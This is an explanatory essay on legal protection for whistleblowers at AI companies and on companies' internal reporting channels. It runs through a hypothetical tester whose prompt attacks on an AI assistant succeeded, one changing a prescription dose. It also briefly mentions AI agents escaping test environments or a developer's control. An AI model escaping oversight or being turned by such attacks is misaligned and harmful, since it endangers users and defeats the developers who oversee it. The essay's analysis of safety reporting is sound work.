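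Clear rules would help whichever side is right. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Its November terms partly do this, since employees at least know that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI if someone unapproved contacts it. But Sydney Von Arx, the AI safety researcher who criticised the terms, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio. Wang worries that even employees who talk "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

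## What the law protects

An employee who is too afraid to speak openly to an auditor may be right that the law offers no protection. Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing employees for making certain reports to certain people, but no American law clearly protects someone who takes a safety concern to an outside evaluator.

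### What a whistleblower law has to define

Every whistleblower law covers only certain people, certain subjects, such as fraud, and reports to certain recipients, such as a regulator or a manager. A law for "employees" may leave out contractors, former employees, and unpaid researchers who test a product from outside. Someone who reports a covered subject to a recipient the law doesn't cover may have no protection.

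Most of these laws protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. This roughly means that they believed what they reported, and that a sensible person with the same training and evidence could have believed it too. Six successful attacks in 40 attempts would probably make it reasonable to believe that the AI assistant is unsafe, even if a larger test later found a much lower rate.

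If the employer retaliates anyway, the outcome depends on who has to prove why it acted, what a winning employee can recover, and what the employee has signed. Many employment contracts have clauses that send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, usually in a closed hearing. Some whistleblower laws override these clauses.

Congress has mostly written whistleblower laws one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists protections for workers in nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989 and later the airlines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the Enron scandal, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. AI has no such federal law. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in Congress with sponsors from both parties. California passed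 SB 53, a safety law for frontier AI developers, in September 2025. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| Law | Who may report | What the report may be about | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley (US, 2002) | Employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors | Certain frauds, or a breach of securities rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate |
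| Dodd-Frank (US, 2010) | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A breach of securities law | The SEC |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
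| California's general law | Employees | A breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body, usually after trying the employer first |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | An internal channel, an authority, or in some cases the public |
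| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the employer who can investigate |

SB 53 covers the smallest group of people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who builds a model but has no part in managing its risks probably doesn't qualify.

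The word "illusion" is a little harsh, because California's general law protects every employee who reports a breach of any state law, including SB 53. The engineer is therefore still protected when reporting that the company has broken SB 53, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees.

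### When the danger is legal

As the third column of the table shows, Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank, California's general law and the EU directive all protect people who report that somebody has broken a rule. The main problem for AI safety is that many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no rule. Legislators usually write safety rules after an accident has shown them what to forbid, and some AI systems are only months old.

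Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee. SB 53 covers some dangers that don't involve breaking the law, but only catastrophic ones, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face break-in comes near that threshold. An employee who predicted it accurately might therefore have had less protection than one who exaggerated the danger.

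An employee of a publicly traded company can sometimes get round the problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect AI staff whose reports involve securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. If executives know that a product is dangerous and tell investors that it is safe, an employee can report the lie. Similarly, if the company with the AI assistant advertises the 0.4% figure, California's general law protects a report from the tester about the advertisement, because false advertising is illegal. If the company advertises nothing, the tester loses that protection, even though customers are in just as much danger.

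Whistleblower protection depends a good deal on other laws, and those that impose general safety duties make the gap smaller. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A European employee who sees managers ignore such a risk can therefore reasonably suspect a breach of the Act.

Some legislatures no longer require that the reported conduct be illegal. New York dropped that requirement for dangers to public health and safety in amendments that took effect in 2022. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety since the late 1990s, whether or not it breaks a law. Neither place has had widespread publicity about abuse of these rules, though that is only weak evidence that they work well.

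### One finding and three listeners

Suppose the assistant can also reorder prescriptions, and that one of the tester's six successful attacks changed a dose. The company is a privately owned frontier developer in California. It has made no public claim about how well the assistant resists attacks, and the tester doesn't know of any law the company is breaking.

**The tester tells the head of safety.** De George and most employers would want the tester to do this. If the company then dismisses the tester for it, Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't help, because the company isn't publicly traded and the report isn't about fraud. Dodd-Frank doesn't help either, because it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled so in 2018 in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a case about an executive dismissed after reporting suspected securities violations only to senior management. California's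 general law applies only if the tester suspects a breach of law. SB 53 applies only if the tester's job includes dealing with critical safety incidents and the tester reasonably believes that one incident could harm more than 50 people in one of the ways the law lists, such as by a model escaping its developer's control.

California courts also let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but the policy must rest on a constitution, statute or regulation. This leaves the same gap, so the tester may well have no claim. A tester who did the same thing in the company's New York office would have a good claim, because a wrong dose is a danger to health. A tester in the Dublin office would have a reasonable chance, depending on whether they could connect the flaw to a duty in the AI Act or another listed law.

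The proposed federal bill would probably protect the California tester, but its wording leaves some doubt. It covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and a company can't fail to respond to a danger nobody has told it about. Read literally, the bill therefore protects the tester's second warning more clearly than the first. A court would probably read it more broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

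**The tester tells an outside evaluator.** None of the seven laws lists outside evaluators. An evaluator such as METR is neither a public agency nor part of the developer's management, even when its staff work in the developer's offices. The developer may have given employees permission to talk to the evaluator, which would help the tester answer an accusation of leaking. But this permission is much weaker than a legal right, because the developer decides what the permission covered.

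The federal bill protects a tester's report to another person "working for the employer" whom the tester reasonably believes can investigate. That might cover a consultant paid by the company, but probably not an evaluator who refuses the company's money to stay independent. The EU directive offers a better model, since it lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, and reports to that organisation count as internal.

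This omission matters more as governments rely more on evaluators. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that California has set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. They also report that the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump that promises independent external auditors. Even auditors who can read every file may miss problems that employees could quickly point out.

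**The tester tells a journalist.** No American law in the table protects this disclosure. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports made to the recipients it lists, which don't include newspapers.

The EU directive protects some public disclosures. Normally the employee must first have reported to an authority and received no proper response, generally within three months. An employee can skip this step if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if going to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The Dublin tester might meet the imminent-danger test, because the launch is two weeks away and could change people's medicines, but would still need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach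 of EU law.

American law gives civil servants more protection. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was taking marshals off overnight flights to save money during a hijacking alert. The agency reversed the plan and later dismissed him, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Federal employees may disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even to the press, unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids it. Congress has therefore already accepted that federal employees may sometimes tell a journalist about a danger even when no law has been broken.

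### Proving why the employer acted

A tester with the right subject and the right listener still has to connect the report to the dismissal. Under an ordinary rule, the employee must prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 and California's general law use an easier test, which has two steps:

1. The employee shows that the report was probably a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision.
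2. The employer then loses unless it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

Suppose the company says it dismissed the tester for sending files through an unapproved app. A judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the warning played some part in the dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the tester over the app anyway. Under the ordinary rule the tester loses, because there is only a 40% chance that the tester would have kept the job without the warning. Under the two-step test, 70% is enough for the first step. Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing", but if it means about 75%, the company's 60% is too low and the tester wins.

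The Supreme Court clarified the first step in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for the Swiss bank UBS and had to certify that his reports gave his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable. The supervisor told him not to alienate the traders, and later recommended that the bank remove him from its headcount. UBS dismissed Murray in February 2012, saying it was cutting jobs.

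A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to. An employer who dismisses a whistleblower without ill will, perhaps believing the employee would be happier elsewhere, still breaks the law if the report contributed to the decision.

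In February 2025 the appeals court again set aside the verdict in Murray's favour, because the trial judge had described a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect" the decision, when the factor must actually have affected it. By then 13 years had passed since the dismissal. Few employees can wait that long, and an employer that can afford good lawyers may reasonably expect most of them to settle or give up.

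Even so, the two-step test deals fairly well with a company that investigates only its critics and finds real breaches by nearly all of them. The critics can show that their reports led to the investigation. The company must then prove that it would have dismissed an employee who had reported nothing for the same breach, so it has to produce records of how it treated colleagues who did the same thing. Outsiders most lack those records in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

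The table compares what happens once a case reaches a judge.

| Law | Proof | What a winner can recover | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Two-step test | Job, lost pay, legal costs | No waiver of rights and no forced arbitration |
| Dodd-Frank | No special test in the statute | Job, double lost pay, legal costs | SEC rules ban agreements that impede reports to it, but courts have enforced arbitration clauses |
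| SB 53 | Two-step test | Court orders against the employer, legal costs | No contract may prevent a protected report |
| California's general law | Two-step test | Damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal costs | No company rule may prevent a protected report, with an exception for trade secrets |
| New York's general law | No special test in the statute | Job, lost pay, legal costs, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation | No ban on forced arbitration |
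| EU directive | The employer must justify any harm that follows a report | Temporary relief and full compensation under national law | No waiver of rights, and confidentiality clauses don't block protected reports |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Two-step test | Job, double lost pay with interest, other losses, legal costs | No waiver of rights and no forced arbitration |

The bill borrows its two-step test from the law for airline workers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies, calls this best practice. The bill also appears to adopt the airline law's deadline for complaints to the Labor Department, which is only 90 days from the retaliation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but that period applies to lawsuits,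 which an employee can file only after complaining to the department and waiting up to 180 days. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer could therefore miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim, despite the six-year period.

### The federal bill in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy. According to the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support. His committee has not sent the bill to the full Senate.

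Grassley has tried two ways around the delay. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. A single objection stopped a bill on data centres that the House had just passed by 417 votes to 3, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Republican senators also blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues report. Grassley's bill didn't pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

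The whistleblower bill's best chance of passing this year is now as an amendment to the defence bill. Legislators were still negotiating the defence bill's final text at the start of December and were focused largely on exports of AI chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the amendment doesn't survive, the whistleblower bill expires with this Congress in early January and its sponsors must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help because many of them have promised to investigate AI companies, though the bill isn't purely partisan, as three of its sponsors are Republicans.

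One of the rival proposals could leave employees worse off. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would establish whistleblower protections, but would also override for three years state laws on how companies develop models. The sponsors then split the 269-page draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that the bills containing most of the package had passed the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

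The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was sent to a different committee. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. If Congress overrode all of SB 53 and passed no whistleblower section, safety staff in California would lose what protection they have for reporting dangers that break no law. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

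### What the bill would miss

The bill protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, considers this its most important feature. Sayidali and colleagues agree and call the bill the strongest proposal, but they identify three gaps in it.

The bill does little for someone who hasn't spoken yet. It stops a company from using a contract to take away a whistleblower's rights, but doesn't penalise the company for asking employees to sign an unlawful contract. An employee who reads "you may not disclose this to anyone" can't easily know that a court would ignore it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when the agreements are unenforceable. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, imposing such an agreement is itself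 an offence, whether or not it silences anybody. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI companies would have given OpenAI's lawyers a reason to delete the non-disparagement clause years before a journalist found it.

The bill doesn't protect unpaid testers, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person concerned. Academics and volunteers find many faults in AI models, and a company can cut off their access or sue them for breaking its terms of service. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a real breach can justify this, but worry that a company will find one when the results are inconvenient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended "safe harbors", or legal protection, for outside evaluators as well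 as protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 gave employees some protection but provided no safe harbour. Rules on dismissal wouldn't help outsiders much, because they have no job at the company to lose. A better rule would stop a company from withdrawing a tester's access because of a finding the tester had reported responsibly.

The bill also doesn't mention shares. Employees of a privately owned company often can't sell theirs until the company arranges a sale, and the company may decide who takes part. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might or might not count the loss of shares as retaliation. Employees have a fair argument that it should, because the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. The amount is harder to settle. Suppose a researcher on a salary of $300,000 loses their job, along with $5 million in unvested shares, and finds similar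 work after a year. Double back pay comes to $600,000, which leaves most of the loss uncovered unless the court also compensates the researcher for the shares, whose price nobody knows for certain. Congress could easily add a sentence naming shares, which would deal with the largest threat that AI companies can make.

The bill also has smaller omissions. It offers whistleblowers no financial reward. AIWI points out that it doesn't protect people who refuse to do something unlawful, so an engineer who declined to delete test results would have to report the order before the bill applied. The bill also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. That exclusion makes sense for a spelling checker, but if the company builds its assistant into a popular email program, its lawyers could argue that the exclusion covers an agent that reads people's messages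 and pays their bills.

### Objections to wider protection

AI companies can fairly object that wider protection puts their trade secrets at risk, since a rival might learn a valuable training method from a few sentences in an employee's complaint. This is a strong objection to protecting every disclosure to a journalist, but a much weaker one to protecting reports to regulators, who routinely handle companies' secrets. An employee can also usually describe a danger without revealing much, as the tester could.

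A federal statute lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The whistleblower bill protects only "lawful" acts and doesn't amend that statute, so a company could argue that the bill doesn't cover such a report because the disclosure was unlawful. If Congress wants employees to report such dangers, it should extend the trade-secret exception to cover them. Companies would lose little, because employees would still have to reveal the secret in confidence.

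National security raises a similar problem with higher stakes. A report that explains how to steal a model, or how a model helps someone make a weapon, could do great harm if it leaked. The bill protects reports to any member of Congress, and those 535 offices have very different standards of security. Still, the bill covers security lapses because a foreign spy may find an unreported flaw before the government does. A sensible compromise would be to name one office with secure systems and technically trained staff to receive the most sensitive reports, and still protect employees who go to Congress if that office ignores them.

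The objection about weak claims is harder to answer, because once a law protects reports of danger as well as reports of crime, employees can claim protection for opinions that nobody can test. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent this. Courts that apply them to federal employees consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. The tester's finding would do well on all three. A court would probably not protect a general fear like Jacob Coxon's, which isn't about a particular danger that a company has failed to deal with.

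Some employees will also abuse the law. A researcher who expects to lose their job for poor work could report a danger first, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it was going to dismiss them anyway. A company that recorded its complaints about the work before the report should be able to prove this, but one that relied on a manager's private impressions may have to keep or pay off someone it had good reason to dismiss. If ten people a year did this and each cost the company $300,000, the total would be $3 million. That is less than the $10 million it would cost to repair the assistant in the earlier example, and far less than a serious accident could cost the company's customers. But the company pays for the false claims while much of the benefit of the true ones goes to other people, so even a well-run company has a financial reason to oppose a law that would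 be good for everyone else.

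## Internal reporting channels at AI companies

Most employees who find something wrong tell their own company first. Three-quarters of the people who won awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to address the matter internally, according to a 2021 SEC report cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*. So whoever runs a company's internal reporting channel usually gets the first chance to act on a risk finding. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to have an anonymous channel but lets them decide most of its design.

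### What a channel needs

Suppose the head of testing has dismissed the 15% figure, and the AI assistant is still due to launch in two weeks. The tester needs to tell someone outside their line of management, because otherwise the head of testing would be judging a complaint about their own conduct. Whoever receives the report needs to be able to reach the board without going through the executives who want to launch.

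They also need to answer quickly. Thirty days is a reasonable time to look into a false expense claim, but by then the assistant would have been on sale for more than two weeks.

Anonymity would do little to protect this tester, because only one person spent the weekend writing 40 new attacks and anyone who reads the report will know who sent it. Anonymity works better when dozens of people could have noticed the problem. Even then, investigators need a way to ask the reporter questions, since they can seldom do much with one vague message.

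The tester therefore depends mostly on the company's promise not to retaliate, and that promise has to cover honest mistakes. If the company protected only people who turned out to be right, the tester would have good reason to run 400 attacks before reporting anything. Somebody also has to record each report, who read it and what they decided. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the reports that go missing are mostly the ones that threaten launch dates.

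### What the companies have published

Of six large American developers, only OpenAI has published a full, general policy on raising concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) came out five months after the row over its non-disparagement agreements. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Transformer questioned how much of the policy was public relations. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026).

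Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial for that reason. Anthropic has a broader policy on breaches of law and company rules but hasn't published it. A tester at Anthropic with the 15% figure would probably need the unpublished policy, because leaked inboxes are serious but unlikely to breach a framework about catastrophes.

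Google and Meta describe their reporting channels in public codes of conduct but keep the details internal. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says in one sentence that staff can raise concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they like and with protection from retaliation. xAI's current safety framework (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of an incident. All six companies have therefore published something about internal reporting. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety, found no public reporting policy from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

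The table combines these documents with companies' answers to the institute in 2026 and, for Google DeepMind and xAI, answers in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Nobody outside the companies has checked the answers.

| Company | Public document | Who receives reports | Anonymity | Deadline for reply | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance team, managers, HR or lawyers | Yes, and investigators can reply | Two working days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | If the compliance team chooses |
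| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Includes an outside service | Yes, and investigators can reply | The institute found none | The institute found no separate route |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct | Includes an ethics officer and an outside party | Yes | Seven days, with a result in 90 | Yes |
| Meta | Code of conduct | For AI risks, the Chief AI Officer and the director of alignment and risk (planned) | Yes | The institute found none | The institute found no separate route |
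| Microsoft | One sentence in its safety framework | The company's general channels | Yes | Not in the framework | Not in the framework |
| xAI | Two words in its safety framework | Managers, HR or lawyers | Yes, but with no stated technical protection | None | None listed |

All the companies except Microsoft, which the institute doesn't grade, say they protect people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. They differ more on what people can report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta say they accept credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a rule. xAI says it accepts only reports of lawbreaking, which would exclude much of what worries its safety staff.

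Meta's planned procedure has a different weakness. Reports about catastrophic risk would end up with the Chief AI Officer, who is well placed to fix a problem with a model but would have a conflict of interest in judging a complaint about their own decision to release it.

### OpenAI's separate track for safety

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed, and it treats safety warnings quite differently from reports of misconduct. If an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two working days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation, it may also contact the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them.

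An OpenAI employee with a safety concern can take it to the compliance team, which reviews it with relevant experts. The policy doesn't say whether these experts work for OpenAI. The team decides whether the right people are making the decision in question with enough information, not whether the concern is right. If they are, the team can close the matter; otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says is not a formal investigation.

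The idea behind this is sensible, because compliance officers can't judge whether a model is safe, but they can find out whether the people launching it have read the tester's report. In the invented company, that check would have caught the slide with the green box and the 0.4% if somebody had compared the slide with the report. The policy doesn't require that comparison, and it gives the tester no right to see the summary sent to management.

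The lack of a deadline is harder to defend, because someone who reports a dangerous launch may not hear back until after it has happened, whereas someone who reports a colleague's false invoice should hear back within two days. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also points out that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board's committee. AIWI counts eight of its 13 earlier recommendations as at least partly met, though OpenAI had begun its revision before it received them. OpenAI's policy also doesn't commit to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. The company may provide both in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can't know whether it does.

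The policy is clearer about going to the authorities. Staff can report to any government body, including California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. In the institute's survey, OpenAI claimed broader protection than the policy gives. It ticked a box saying that it fully protects outside disclosures, in a question that also mentioned journalists and civil-society groups, but its note beside the answer mentions only government agencies.

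The same document's examples of misconduct include "using non-approved communication channels" and disclosing confidential information to third parties without authorisation. So more than eight months before it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI had a written rule that could cover the use of Signal. This supports its statement that its policies were clear, but is not evidence that it normally enforced them.

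### What the graders can see

Three sets of graders have looked at the companies from outside, and each can see something different.

AIWI's campaign, which has more than 35 signatories, rates companies only on whether they have published their policy and its results. AIWI places only OpenAI at the level where outsiders can read the policy. It places no company at the next level, which requires evidence such as the number of reports, what came of them and how many of the people who made them later left. It gives Anthropic no credit for a partial policy. AIWI admits that a company could do well on this scale by publishing a very bad policy.

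*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, was 20%. A developer that copied its rivals' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, which suggests that most developers could do much better without devising new practices.

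Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and that seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. This matters for reporting channels because risk executives and internal auditors could receive a report without having a stake in a product launch. The researchers could assess only what companies had put in their frameworks, so the scores miss good arrangements that a company hasn't published and don't show whether it follows its own framework.

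The Future of Life Institute's index also uses survey answers and news reports. The institute scored reporting policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, and the averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. Google's score is based mainly on what Google told the institute. The institute also apparently made at least one mistake, giving OpenAI zero for letting investigators communicate with anonymous reporters, which OpenAI's policy expressly provides for. The overall score seems to be an average of five category averages, so changing that zero to a ten would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to 5.6. The order of the top three therefore means very little, though the gap between them and xAI is real.

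No company scored any points for measuring whether its channel works or for letting an outsider certify it. Microsoft has published very little about AI reports, but the institute names it among the large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Publishing them is not unusual, since 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a study AIWI cites did so.

Outsiders can also learn little about how a company behaves from a decent policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute's panellists who reviewed Meta thought this undermined its reasonable policy scores. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI or OpenAI's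 dismissals in October.

Employees can see things about their company's reporting channel that graders can't, and some don't like what they see. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading AI companies, and found that many didn't know about their company's channel or didn't understand it. One felt uncomfortable asking about the procedure. Another said that managers were automatically told who had taken the whistleblowing training. People who talk to a whistleblowers' charity are probably more suspicious than their colleagues, so these interviews can't show how common the distrust is. A company could survey its own staff in an afternoon, but none has published the results of such a survey.

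### Millions of reports and a few test calls

The best evidence that internal channels do any good comes from ordinary companies. The accounting researchers Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. According to AIWI's summary of the study, firms with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. In a 2018 article about the work, the researchers reported that a firm whose staff used the system much more than average (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less to settle them.

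This result fits what Edmondson found in hospitals, where the better-led units recorded more errors. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because good managers may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. If so, installing a hotline under bad managers would achieve little. Most reports to such systems also concern personnel matters, not dangerous products. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a busy hotline means a company is in trouble.

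The hotline also has to work, which a grader can't confirm just by asking whether a company has one. Eugene Soltes (2020), of Harvard Business School, contacted the hotlines of almost 250 companies with invented concerns. About a fifth had obstacles that would hinder a real report, such as phone lines that didn't connect or web addresses that didn't work.

A board member could test an AI company's internal reporting channel by filing an invented report on a Friday evening about a flaw in a model due out on Monday, and recording when it reached someone able to stop the release. Such a test would be easy to run, but nobody seems to have tried it on AI companies. It would show whether somebody responds to a report, though not whether they fix the problem.

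### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of near misses, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, under what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

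NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts can telephone a reporter with questions, and they then remove the names and send back a dated slip as proof that the person reported. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided that

- the pilot sent the report within ten days;
- the breach was accidental, and involved no crime or accident;
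- the FAA has not found the pilot in breach of the rules in the previous five years.

People have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In Levitt and Snyder's terms, the system rewards people for bad news, with immunity instead of money. The FAA gives up little in return, because it waives only penalties for honest mistakes, most of which it would never have discovered.

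Parts of the aviation reporting system would transfer well to an AI company. Jasmine Wang has described opening an executive's email by accident and telling the executive within minutes. Under a rule like the FAA's, her prompt report would have protected her from punishment for that mistake. A company could promise the same protection for any accidental breach of confidentiality that an employee reports within ten days, and it would learn about many more leaks. The promise wouldn't cover a deliberate decision to use Signal. An independent body could also pass warnings between rival developers, which nobody did between United and TWA. If one developer's agents escape from a test environment, the others need to know how it happened, but not whose agents they were.

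Removing names works less well at AI companies than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, but perhaps six people work on a particular safeguard, so a report with enough detail to be useful may identify its author. Immunity is also harder to arrange. The FAA can promise it because pilots fear punishment by the FAA, but AI researchers mostly fear their employer, so the employer would have to make the promise and somebody else would have to be able to enforce it.

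### Nuclear engineers and diplomats

The aviation system is for mistakes and near misses, so it would not help the tester much, whose problem is a disagreement with a manager. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, has a procedure for technical disagreements. An employee who thinks the agency has made a wrong technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency appoints a small panel of people who took no part in the decision, and normally chooses one member from names the employee suggests. The panel reports in writing, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. Once the case is closed, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file.

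Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the reactors could withstand an earthquake on a newly discovered fault nearby. The panel disagreed with him, the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running.

Peck lost, but the procedure did most of what a good one should. People with relevant expertise examined his argument and answered it in writing, and outsiders could read both sides and decide for themselves. Its main weakness was that the panel and the final judges all worked for the agency whose decision he was challenging. It also took about a year, which is acceptable for a geological fault that may not slip for centuries but too long for a product launch. An AI company could use a similar panel, let the employee suggest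 a member, and give the panel three days to respond. If it couldn't settle the matter in that time, it could at least say whether the launch should wait.

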